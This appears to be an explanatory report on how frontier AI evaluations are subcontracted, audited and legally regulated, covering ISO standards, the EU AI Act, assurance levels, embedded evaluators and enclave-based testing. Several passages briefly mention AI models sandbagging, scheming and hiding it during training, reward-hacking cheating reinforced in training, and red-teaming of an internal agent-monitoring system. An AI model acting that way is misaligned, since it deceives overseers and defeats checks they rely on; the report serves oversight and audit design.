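Clause 6.2.2.2 even lets a certifier use a body that is not independent, such as the client's own laboratory. The certifier must then manage the work so that there is confidence in the results, and keep records that justify this confidence. A certificate can therefore rest partly on tests the manufacturer ran, but the certifier is still responsible for relying on them.

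European Accreditation's *Question 38.16 Outsourcing in ISO/IEC 17065, 6.2.2* (2019) says that a certifier can outsource its certification activities, including evaluation, but not the certification decision. A certifier had asked whether it could outsource anything the standard did not directly forbid. No clause explicitly reserves the decision for the certifier, but European Accreditation derives this rule from clause 7.6.3, which requires whoever decides to work for the certifier or for an entity under its control. Clause 7.6.2 adds that this person must not have taken part in the evaluation.

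Clause 7.5.2 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 expressly forbids certifiers from outsourcing decisions to grant, refuse, maintain, renew, suspend, restore or withdraw certification, or to expand or reduce its scope. Clause 7.5.3 makes the certifier responsible for all the activities it does outsource. A question in the *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* restates the requirement in clause 5.1.3 that the certifier must be responsible for its certification decisions and retain authority over them.

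AI evaluators rarely issue certificates, but they make a comparable decision when they conclude what a score means. ISO/IEC 17025 comes close to requiring the laboratory to make that decision itself. It requires someone to review and authorise results before the laboratory releases them, requires the report to identify who authorised it, and allows only authorised staff to release opinions and interpretations (7.8.1.1, 7.8.2.1 o and 7.8.7.1). An evaluator that copied a subcontractor's conclusion into its own report, without having anyone competent to question it, would in practice have outsourced the decision.

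Applying the certification rules to AI would take some judgement. ANAB advises certifiers that they must decide which standard's requirements apply to each evaluation activity, including outsourced ones, and that the choice is sometimes only a "best fit". For a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, the best fit would probably be ISO/IEC 17025. The clauses described here are from the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065, and their numbers may change soon. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), has published the final draft of a new edition for comment until 28 October 2026.

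### Article 33 of the EU AI Act

The notified bodies of EU law have a subcontracting rule with legal force. Article 33 of the AI Act has four paragraphs:

1. A notified body that subcontracts specific tasks, or uses a subsidiary for them, must ensure that the subcontractor or subsidiary meets the requirements of Article 31. It must also inform the notifying authority, the national body that designates and monitors it.
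2. The notified body takes full responsibility for the tasks that its subcontractors and subsidiaries perform.
3. It may use them only with the agreement of the provider, meaning the developer of the AI system. It must publish a list of its subsidiaries.
4. It must keep the documents on their qualifications and their work at the authority's disposal for five years after the subcontracting ends.

The public list covers subsidiaries but not subcontractors, so outsiders may be unable to find out who did the work, even though the authority can. The authority must be told about a subcontractor but does not have to approve it. The provider must agree, so the company under assessment can veto who helps to assess it. A provider might have good reasons to use the veto, such as protecting trade secrets from a competitor's partner, but could also use it to keep out a demanding specialist.

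Under Article 31, subcontractors must be independent of the provider and have no direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They may not do work that threatens their independence, particularly consultancy, and they need the integrity and technical competence for the task. Read literally, the reference to Article 31 also covers its first paragraph, which requires a notified body to have legal personality and to be established under a member state's law. A British evaluator or a freelance biologist could not meet that requirement, and it is not yet clear whether authorities will insist on it.

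Paragraph 11 of Article 31 requires the notified body to have enough in-house competence to evaluate what outside parties do on its behalf, and permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI system. Without this requirement, a body could take "full responsibility" for work it did not understand. BSI (2026), which runs a notified body and has a commercial interest in the rules, points out that authorities have assessed existing medical-device bodies for competence in medical devices, not in AI. Such a body could find it hard to judge an AI subcontractor's work.

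Annex VII, which sets out the assessment procedure, may restrict subcontracting further. If a notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must "itself directly" carry out adequate tests, as appropriate. Article 33 allows notified bodies to subcontract specific tasks, and the Act does not specify how the two provisions apply together. A cautious notified body would run such tests with its own staff.

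Notified bodies assess only some high-risk AI systems. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at the German accreditation body, maps the procedures. A biometric system has to go to a notified body unless its provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications, in which case the provider may check the system itself. Providers of systems for the other listed high-risk uses, such as education, employment and law enforcement, follow an internal procedure without a notified body. AI built into regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, counts as high-risk on that basis only if the product law already requires a third-party assessment. Article 33 then applies to the part of that assessment that concerns the AI Act.

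The Act regulates general-purpose models, including frontier models, in a separate chapter that places duties on their developers and requires no certificate from a notified body. Article 33 therefore did not apply to METR, or to anyone it might have hired, when it measured how long GPT-5 could work autonomously. The article could apply if a company built a frontier model into a system that needed third-party assessment, such as one for biometric identification. But the notified body would be assessing that system against the high-risk requirements, and might never ask whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

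The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, would have let the EU's AI Office entrust notified bodies with assessments of certain high-risk systems based on general-purpose AI models. BSI welcomed the idea but objected that the proposal left it unclear whether notified bodies would perform full assessments, run specific tests or only advise. Even on the widest reading, the proposal covered assessments of high-risk systems, not the tests that developers commission before releasing a frontier model. For those tests, Article 33 is useful only as a template for a contract.

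### Divided responsibility in financial audit

Financial auditing has long had an alternative to making one body responsible for everything. A group of companies often has one main auditor and other firms that audit its subsidiaries, perhaps in other countries. American and international rules differ on what the main auditor may then tell shareholders.

The PCAOB, which regulates the audits of US-listed companies, allows a lead auditor to divide responsibility with another firm under its standard AS 1206. The lead auditor's report must state the division clearly and disclose the size of the other firm's portion, for example as a share of total assets or revenue. Among other conditions, the other firm must confirm in writing that it is independent and followed PCAOB standards. If the lead auditor cannot or does not want to divide responsibility, it must supervise the other firm's work and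 take responsibility for the whole audit.

Under the international standard, ISA 600, the group auditor remains responsible for the opinion on the whole group. Its report must not refer to the other auditors unless law or regulation requires it to. When they do require it, the report must also state that the reference does not reduce the group auditor's responsibility.

Under the American method, readers learn that another firm audited, say, 30 per cent of the assets, and can look at that firm's report and reputation. But they have to work out for themselves how much assurance the two reports give together, and the lead auditor has less reason to examine the other firm's work closely. Under ISA 600, readers can hold one firm to account, and that firm has a strong reason to check everything because it can't blame anyone else in its report. Readers don't learn who did the work, though, and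 can't tell from the report if the group auditor supervised it badly.

Whether a lead evaluator divides responsibility for an AI test should depend on whether the parts can stand alone. In financial auditing, a subsidiary has its own accounts, which another firm can audit and report on separately. Similarly, one evaluator could test a model's hacking ability while another tested its knowledge of biology, and each could sign its own report. The lead evaluator could then divide responsibility openly without confusing anyone. But if one firm writes the questions and another grades the answers, there is only one score, and neither firm can vouch for it alone, so someone has to take responsibility for the whole test.

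The share of work subcontracted is also a weaker guide to its importance in AI testing than in financial auditing. An auditor can measure a subsidiary's importance in money, but a subcontractor that handles only 5 per cent of a test's questions might handle the ones that determine whether the model is judged dangerous. A report that divides responsibility should therefore state which conclusions depend on the other firm's work. For a single test, the best default seems to be the ISO/IEC 17025 approach, in which the laboratory labels outside results but remains responsible for its report. This gives readers most of the information that AS 1206 provides while keeping one party responsible, as ISA 600 does.

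### A subcontracted biology test, link by link

In an invented example, a developer asks an accredited laboratory to test how well its new model answers questions about growing viruses. The laboratory tests software, and its accreditation would not cover the biology. It has no biologists, so it subcontracts the test to a specialist firm. The firm writes 200 questions, runs the model and has an AI grader mark every answer. It also pays outside biologists to mark 40 of the answers as a check on the AI grader. The developer has decided to add safeguards if the model gets at least half the questions right.

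The AI grader accepts 88 of the 200 answers, a score of 44 per cent, which is below the threshold. The firm reports that the AI grader and the biologists agreed on 33 of the 40 answers, or 82.5 per cent. If the contract required 80 per cent agreement, the test passes its quality check.

In six of the seven disagreements, however, the biologists accepted an answer that the AI grader had rejected. Overall, the biologists accepted 22 of the 40 answers and the AI grader accepted 17, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. If the same difference holds for all 200 answers, and the biologists are right, the model's true score is about 56.5 per cent and the developer should add the safeguards. Because only 40 answers were marked twice, this estimate has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, so the true score could be on either side of the threshold. The laboratory should have the biologists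 mark the remaining 160 answers before it issues a report.

The laboratory will do so only if someone there asks about the direction of the errors as well as the rate of agreement. Asking doesn't require a biologist, but judging which grader was right about the six answers does, so the laboratory needs its own biologist or one who does not work for the firm. Article 31 would require a notified body to have that competence in-house, and a developer could ask the same of any evaluator that subcontracts.

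Each link needs its own check:

| Link | Check needed | How a missed check would show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer supplies the model | The laboratory records the exact version and settings | The report gives only the model's brand name, or a version that differs from the one released |
| Laboratory hires the firm | The developer approves the firm, and the laboratory verifies its competence in biology | The developer first sees the firm's name in the report, or never sees it |
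| Firm writes the questions and answer key | A biologist from outside the firm reviews a sample before the test | Strong experts "fail" the same questions as the model |
| Firm hires the biologists | The firm verifies their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and slips in answers whose correct marks it already knows | Nobody can tell who marked which answer, or graders accept planted errors |
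| Firm uses the AI grader | The firm fixes the grader's version and compares its marks with the biologists' in both directions | Scores jump on the day of a software update, or most errors favour one result |
| Laboratory issues the report | A named person reviews the evidence, labels the firm's results and states the uncertainty | The laboratory's report matches the firm's word for word |

Several of these checks closely match ones in ISO/IEC 17025, which lists blind samples and repeat tests by a different method as ways to monitor results (7.7.1). The standard counts software as equipment, so a laboratory that followed it would verify the AI grader before using it and record its version (6.4.4 and 6.4.13). If the supplier updated the grader halfway through the 200 answers, the laboratory would have to check whether the change affected the marks and, if so, revalidate the method (7.2.2.2).

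If the biologists work as individuals under the firm's supervision and procedures, they are external personnel, and the firm must make sure that they are competent and impartial (6.2.1). If the firm buys the marking from another company, that company is a further subcontractor. The firm's customer is the laboratory, so the firm would ask the laboratory to approve the arrangement. The standard does not expressly require the laboratory to pass the request on to the developer, so the developer may rely on the result without having been asked to approve the arrangement. The laboratory can prevent this by naming every organisation in the chain when it first asks for approval, and by forbidding the firm to add others without consent.

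It also matters who supplies the AI grader. If it is one of the developer's own models, the developer has in effect supplied part of the marking. The laboratory might then treat the marks as customer-supplied information and disclaim responsibility for them. That would leave the developer responsible for the score, even though it has the most to gain from a low one. Using an AI grader from another supplier avoids this problem, and the firm that chose the grader is then responsible to the laboratory for the grader's errors, as it is for the biologists' errors.

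If the errors come to light only after the developer has released the model, the correction has to pass through the same parties. The firm re-marks the answers, and the laboratory reviews the new marks and issues an amended report that clearly identifies what has changed and, where appropriate, why (7.8.8.1). The developer then has to decide whether to add the safeguards it would have added at 56.5 per cent. The laboratory's records should show who marked each answer and who checked the marks (7.5.1), so the developer can tell from a blank entry for the checker that the check was missed.

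## Checking tests that the developer runs itself

In a subcontracted test, each organisation can check the work of the one before it. But when a developer runs its own safety test, the same company builds the model, writes the questions, marks the answers and keeps the records. An auditor can vouch for the parts it has examined, but readers still have to trust the developer for the rest.

Suppose a developer claims that its new model "does not cross our cyber threshold". It set the model 100 hacking exercises, having decided beforehand to add safeguards if the model completed 40 or more, and the model completed 31. The claim could mislead in at least five ways:

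- The developer ran the test several times and reported the lowest score.
- It gave the model too little time or poor tools, so the score understates what the model can do.
- It tested an early checkpoint and released a stronger version.
- It uses a more capable model inside the company and never tested that one.
- Somebody altered the records.

Most of these could happen without anyone being dishonest, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

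### Six ways to check the claim

| Way of checking | What the auditor can vouch for | What stays the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | The conclusion follows from the stated facts | Every fact, including the 31 |
| Reviewing method and logs | The method was sensible and the logs add up to 31 | That these are all the logs, and that nobody altered them |
| Witnessing the test | The score of this run, on the settings the auditor saw | That the model is the one for release, and that no earlier run went better |
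| Repeating a sample | The results of the exercises it ran again | The other exercises, and which model it was given |
| Running independent tests | Its own score for the model it was given | Which model that was, and how the developer ran its own test |
| Standing access inside the company | How staff tested the model and decided what to do, wherever the auditor looked | Whatever the company keeps off limits or the auditor had no time to read |

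Reviewers can sometimes use material that is not in the published text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a report by Anthropic. The reviewers had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence the public could not see.

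In its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR also asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions the review would depend on. The answers were still Anthropic's own claims, but it is easier to hold a company to specific written answers than to a general impression of openness. METR could not publish the answers, though, so outsiders could not compare them with later events.

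Logs let an auditor find faults that nobody would mention in a report, such as an exercise that was impossible to solve or a run that ended because the model ran out of time. But the developer supplies the logs and could leave some out. If staff ran the hacking test five times and supplied the logs of one run, those logs would look complete. An auditor can reduce this risk by asking for the machines' billing or scheduling records, which would show the other four runs.

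Witnessing suits a test that a technician can perform on one appliance in an afternoon. A hacking evaluation may run for days on many machines at once, so live access to the records would be more useful to a witness than being in the room. The auditor should also note which model file the staff loaded, because a test could be run honestly but on the wrong model.

Repeating a sample of the exercises works best when the auditor picks them after the developer has reported its results, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will be repeated. The number of exercises to repeat depends on the size of the error the auditor wants to catch. If the repeated results agree with the original ones, the developer probably recorded its scores honestly, but it may still have given the model poor tools in both runs.

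Independent tests can expose that problem because the evaluator brings its own tools and exercises. How much they reveal depends on the evaluator's access to the model, information and time, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found are often limited. They propose a common way to describe model access so that readers can tell a thorough evaluation from a hurried one. Even a thorough evaluation has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings of the test.

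An evaluator with standing access can follow up on what it finds. It might hear in a meeting that a colleague got a much higher score with different tools, which a request for logs would not have revealed. But an evaluator could spend a year inside a company without running a hacking test, and running an excellent one remotely would not show it how the developer ran its own. An auditor who has to vouch for the 31 would do better to combine methods, for example by repeating a sample to check the record and running its own exercises to check the conclusion.

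### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. Auditors in other industries already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. The four AI Assurance Levels extend that idea, and at the highest level an audit's conclusions would hold even if the company were determined to cheat. Each level gives the auditor more access, in addition to the access granted at the level below.

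| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still assumes | Estimated readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Remote use of several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information about that system | The company's statements are largely true | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
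| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The computing hardware as well; tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

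At AAL-1, an auditor of the cyber claim would run its own private exercises for a few weeks. If the model could plainly write working attacks, standard methods should reveal it. If they didn't, the auditor could report that it found no evidence of dangerous hacking ability in the time available, which is a much weaker statement than "the model does not cross the threshold". The auditor would miss an ability that only skilled elicitation brings out, and it could not rule out deliberate concealment. It would also rely on the developer's statement of which version it had tested.

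An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's 100 exercises, read a sample of the logs and interview the people who ran the test. It would also check the company's records to see whether the release followed the company's own rules, and look for sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability on a test. It could compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and released models to find out whether they were the same model. These steps should expose selective reporting, careless testing and the switch from an early checkpoint to a stronger one. But a company could still deceive the auditor by keeping a second model out of its records.

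Hiding that second model becomes difficult at AAL-3. The auditor would have a full account of the company's computing power, so a large undisclosed training run should leave a gap in that account. The auditor would also follow major decisions as staff made them, and Brundage and colleagues expect it to detect most concealment. Deception could still succeed if it compromised the monitoring or if several parties colluded.

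AAL-4 addresses that possibility. Its measures include destroying samples of hardware to look for tampering and paying whistleblowers to report unaccounted computing power or theft. The level draws on arms control and is intended for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. It would be excessive for an ordinary release, even if it were feasible.

The level of an audit also indicates what the auditor can fairly be held responsible for. Unlike an AAL-1 auditor, an AAL-2 auditor promises to notice, at least in the areas it samples, if the developer in the example secretly reports the lowest of five scores. A lead auditor at AAL-2 also takes responsibility for its subcontractors. An agreement should therefore state the level for each claim. Otherwise, a developer could commission a three-week check of one model and let readers believe that the auditor had examined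 the whole company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their definition of AAL-2 requires accredited evaluators, but no such accreditation appears to exist yet, so a contract for an AAL-2 audit in late 2026 should specify what evidence of competence will be accepted instead.

### Evaluators inside the company

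Outside evaluators had much weaker rights a few years ago. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier post, warns readers not to describe METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. METR did the work under non-disclosure agreements, and the post calls it an informal pilot or research collaboration that provided no meaningful oversight.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This included access to the raw text in which the models reason before acting. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The assessment window was one month.

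Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic went further on 15 October, announcing that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed TechCrunch's reporting.

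METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. These terms followed difficult negotiations. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, to protect their trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR had published proposals for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

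METR is so far the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report on these terms.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
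- The highest tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

Anthropic's outside evaluators differ greatly in how free they are to report bad news. When an evaluator with the least freedom publishes a favourable review, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

METR's arrangement appears closest to AAL-2 on the AI Assurance Levels scale. METR's access to people and internal systems goes well beyond AAL-1. AAL-3 would require authority to examine everything and full access to the models, which is hard to reconcile with keeping their architecture off limits. It would also require several auditors and an oversight body that could inspect the audit itself. METR does meet one AAL-3 condition, that the money come from someone other than the audited company. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, although it uses free model access that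 they provide.

The exclusion of legally privileged information may prove to be the most important limit. Companies often investigate serious incidents through their lawyers, as OpenAI did in part after the attack on Hugging Face, and the documents from those investigations may be privileged. An embedded evaluator could then see the everyday records of a test but not the investigation of a serious incident. An agreement can prevent this by requiring the developer to keep a factual record of each incident outside the privileged file.

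In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He also expects METR to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the volume of reading that comes with employee-level access. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement in the same article as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

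Krell is probably right about coverage, but he mainly objects to calling the result an audit of the company. Six people could thoroughly examine one claim, such as the hacking threshold, if they could choose the claim and their report listed what they had left out. The greater danger is that outsiders, and eventually Anthropic's own staff, will assume METR has read everything it had access to. Nobody would then take responsibility for a problem in an unread file. METR and Anthropic could avoid that by agreeing on which documents METR commits to reviewing and which it may consult as needed.

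An evaluator's independence is harder to establish. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even without a fee. Bank examiners face less of this problem because the bank can't dismiss them. METR's right to publish protects it against censorship of a finished report, but gives it less protection against a company that declines to renew the arrangement.

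The evaluator also becomes a target for attackers. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, records two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets needs security closer to theirs, and the agreement that gives it access should also require it to maintain that security.

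OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News, but its known arrangements are shorter. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. Unlike reading a description of a safeguard, such exercises show whether it works, but they cover one system for a few weeks. Both developers were also among the six companies that pledged, in the White House document of September 2026, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR described these steps as voluntary and noted that, without uniform rules, the balance of power is tilted against evaluators.

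Apollo Research proposes that outsiders assess the training run as well as test the finished model, according to a summary in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Apollo argues that a tendency to scheme could appear partway through training and then become hidden before the model is finished, which is when everybody tests it. Assessors would test intermediate versions, examine the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs.

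Developers already do some of this work themselves, but outsiders cannot check their conclusions without seeing confidential evidence. When METR and Redwood staff investigated the Hugging Face attack, the agreed scope excluded the question of how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. That question was important, because OpenAI's own analysis found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run and that training then reinforced it. Embedded evaluators could answer it if their terms cover training records as well as the tests that come afterwards.

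### Testing a model without showing the developer the questions

An evaluator that runs its own test on a developer's systems usually has to send its questions there. The developer could then train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next score would mean little. The evaluator could avoid this by running its own copy of the model, but it would need the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which developers guard as their most valuable property. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that it could protect its questions.

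They tested a way round this with a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything it holds in memory. It works as follows:

1. One party rents the enclave from a cloud company. The chip contains secret numbers from the factory, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of all the software it has loaded.
2. The developer and the evaluator each compare that fingerprint with the software they expect. They send nothing until it matches.
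3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads its questions, along with the code each needs. Either can hide sensitive lines of code, but a tool checks that the hidden lines use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
4. Both approve the code. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they have agreed on.

The pilot, which Google announced in August 2026, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, used reserve questions from the AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed before. The questions covered hazards including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and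 Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the model's answers. An earlier trial in 2024 had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data, so this was the first time that both the model and the questions were confidential.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the design. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect or restrict all the code, because removing all of Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched its published source. Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint.

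An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) mentions this limit near the end, but it deserves more weight because the cloud company in this pilot was Google, which also owned the model and had the strongest interest in the questions. The paper states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It would be safer to say that Google could not have seen them without subverting its own systems. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with someone else verifying the fingerprint, would remove much of the remaining need for trust.

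Even with secret questions, outsiders must still take the developer's word for other things. The fingerprint identifies the software in the enclave, but Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights Google supplied match those it serves to customers. The pilot fitted on a single graphics chip, and larger models would need many connected machines. Hacking exercises would also need tools and a simulated network inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues only speculate about this use, suggesting that an enclave could halt automatically if a model tampered with its test environment.

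The arrangement gives the evaluator more responsibility. According to MINT Research, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report. Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, so it could not spot a faulty answer key. Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to have a chance to correct factual errors, and secrecy removes much of that chance. An evaluator that keeps its questions secret should therefore have a second organisation check its grading. The pilot showed that the method can work, but it did not establish how safe the model is. The public has even less evidence than Google, because nobody published a safety score for Gemini.

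### Manufacturers that test their own products

Other industries have relied on manufacturers' own tests for decades, and some of their rules could transfer to AI. IECEE, an international certification system for electrical products, allows testing at a manufacturer's premises in four stages. At stage 1, staff from an independent laboratory run the tests with the manufacturer's equipment. At stage 2, the manufacturer's staff run them while the laboratory's staff watch. At stages 3 and 4, the manufacturer tests with less and less direct supervision, subject to assessment and spot checks. Whichever stage is used, an independent certification body issues the certificate.

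The manufacturer earns trust by showing that its results hold up, so the outsider doesn't have to keep watching every test. An AI developer could do the same, starting with fully witnessed hacking tests and moving to spot checks after several clean ones. But a kettle test stays much the same from one model of kettle to the next, while AI developers change their tests and their models together. A good record on last year's exercises is weak evidence that staff can draw out the abilities of a new model. A developer that changes its method should therefore return to a witnessed stage.

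US consumer-product law requires third-party testing of children's products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission may accept a laboratory that the manufacturer owns, known as a firewalled laboratory, if this protects consumers at least as well as using an independent one. The laboratory must have procedures that shield its results from undue influence. It must tell the Commission immediately if anyone tries to hide or influence a result, and its staff must be able to report such pressure confidentially.

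A developer could build part of this firewall right away by giving its testing team a separate budget and forbidding product managers to alter results. But it cannot create the reporting line to a government agency by itself. Without that line, a tester who is pressured has to complain to the company applying the pressure. Until the line exists, an embedded evaluator could receive such complaints, though it could act on them only by publishing.

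Delegation can fail badly, as it did in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. Boeing still paid these employees and managed their careers. MCAS, new flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It played a central part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

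The US House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the delay catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing also made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that important FAA staff did not fully understand the system.

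The FAA was still formally responsible for certifying the aircraft but had lost the knowledge it needed to do so. Delegating routine work on familiar parts would have been less dangerous, but MCAS was new, its risk depended on how pilots would react, and it changed after the early assessments. Frontier models share all three features. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve the authorised individuals and forbids manufacturers from interfering with their work.

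Anthropic does not pay the METR staff who work inside the company, so, unlike Boeing's authorised employees, they do not depend on the company they are checking for a salary or promotion. But METR cannot stop a release, whereas those Boeing employees had the FAA's authority, at least on paper. The Boeing case supports requiring an AI developer's internal testers to report directly to the outside auditor any result that could change a safety conclusion. It also supports reopening that conclusion if the model later changes.

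### When the auditor helped to design the test

An auditor who helps a developer improve its test may later have to judge the improved version. Accountants' ethics rules call this a self-review threat to independence, because people are reluctant to find fault with their own work. Article 31 of the EU AI Act restricts consultancy by notified bodies for a similar reason. If the principle were applied strictly to AI, auditors could not help design tests at all.

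The threat exists in current practice. METR recommended changes to the method of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments, and OpenAI adopted some of them. If METR later audited a claim based on the same method, it would partly be judging its own advice. The monitoring exercises raise the same issue. If Anthropic repaired its system as METR suggested and then cited the repaired system as evidence of safety, someone other than METR would need to check the repair.

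AVERI had a milder form of the problem in the double-blind pilot. Trask and colleagues disclose that its representatives took part in the working groups that produced AILuminate's hazard definitions and violation criteria. AVERI staff then graded Gemini's answers. AVERI could still vouch for how Gemini performed under those criteria, but it was less well placed to judge whether the criteria were right.

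One reply is that keeping auditors out of test design would let the developer choose its own test. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria instead of only validating the ones a company has selected. In the cyber example, an auditor that could only confirm the score of 31 would have to accept 100 easy exercises. Writing harder ones is part of the auditor's job, and using them to test the model is not reviewing its own work, because the auditor did not build the model.

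Another reply is that few people know how to build these tests, and most of them learned by working with developers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes a division of labour in which METR develops evaluation methods that a government, another outside body or a company's internal team can then use. This would separate the designer from the auditor while still using the designer's expertise. METR now does much more reviewing than that description suggests, so the separation is harder to maintain.

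The replies succeed for tests that the auditor designs and runs itself, as long as another expert reviews the questions and the scoring. They are weaker when the auditor advises on a test that the developer then runs and cites, because the auditor has an interest in finding that its advice worked, even if it is expert and acts in good faith. Refusing to give advice would be a poor solution, because the developer would then repeat known mistakes until the final report.

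Both parties can instead keep a list of the auditor's recommendations and what the developer did about each. A second auditor then checks the parts that changed as a result, while the original auditor checks everything else. For example, if METR had advised the developer to give its model more time in the hacking exercises, a second auditor would judge whether the extra time was enough, but METR could still check whether the logs support the score of 31.

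## What the law requires of developers, evaluators and auditors

As of early November 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require a developer to let an outsider test a frontier model before release. METR, for example, works inside Anthropic because both organisations agreed to it. Illinois comes closest to such a requirement. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and does not have to test any model. The other laws mostly require developers to assess their own models, publish some information about the results and report serious incidents.

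Three states have passed laws on frontier developers: Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors instead. Neither these laws nor the EU AI Act transfers a developer's duty to an outside party it hires.

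| Law | Developers covered | Who tests or audits | What the outsider owes the regulator | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed uses and in some regulated products | The provider, or a notified body for some systems | Reports on certificates and records of subcontracting | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, for providers and notified bodies | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) |
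| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The developer; the Commission can also evaluate | Nothing, unless the Commission appointed it | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, for the developer | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | An independent auditor, every year | Nothing directly; the developer sends the report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, for the developer | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
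| New York RAISE | As in Illinois | The developer; outsiders are optional | Nothing | As in Illinois | 1 January 2027 |
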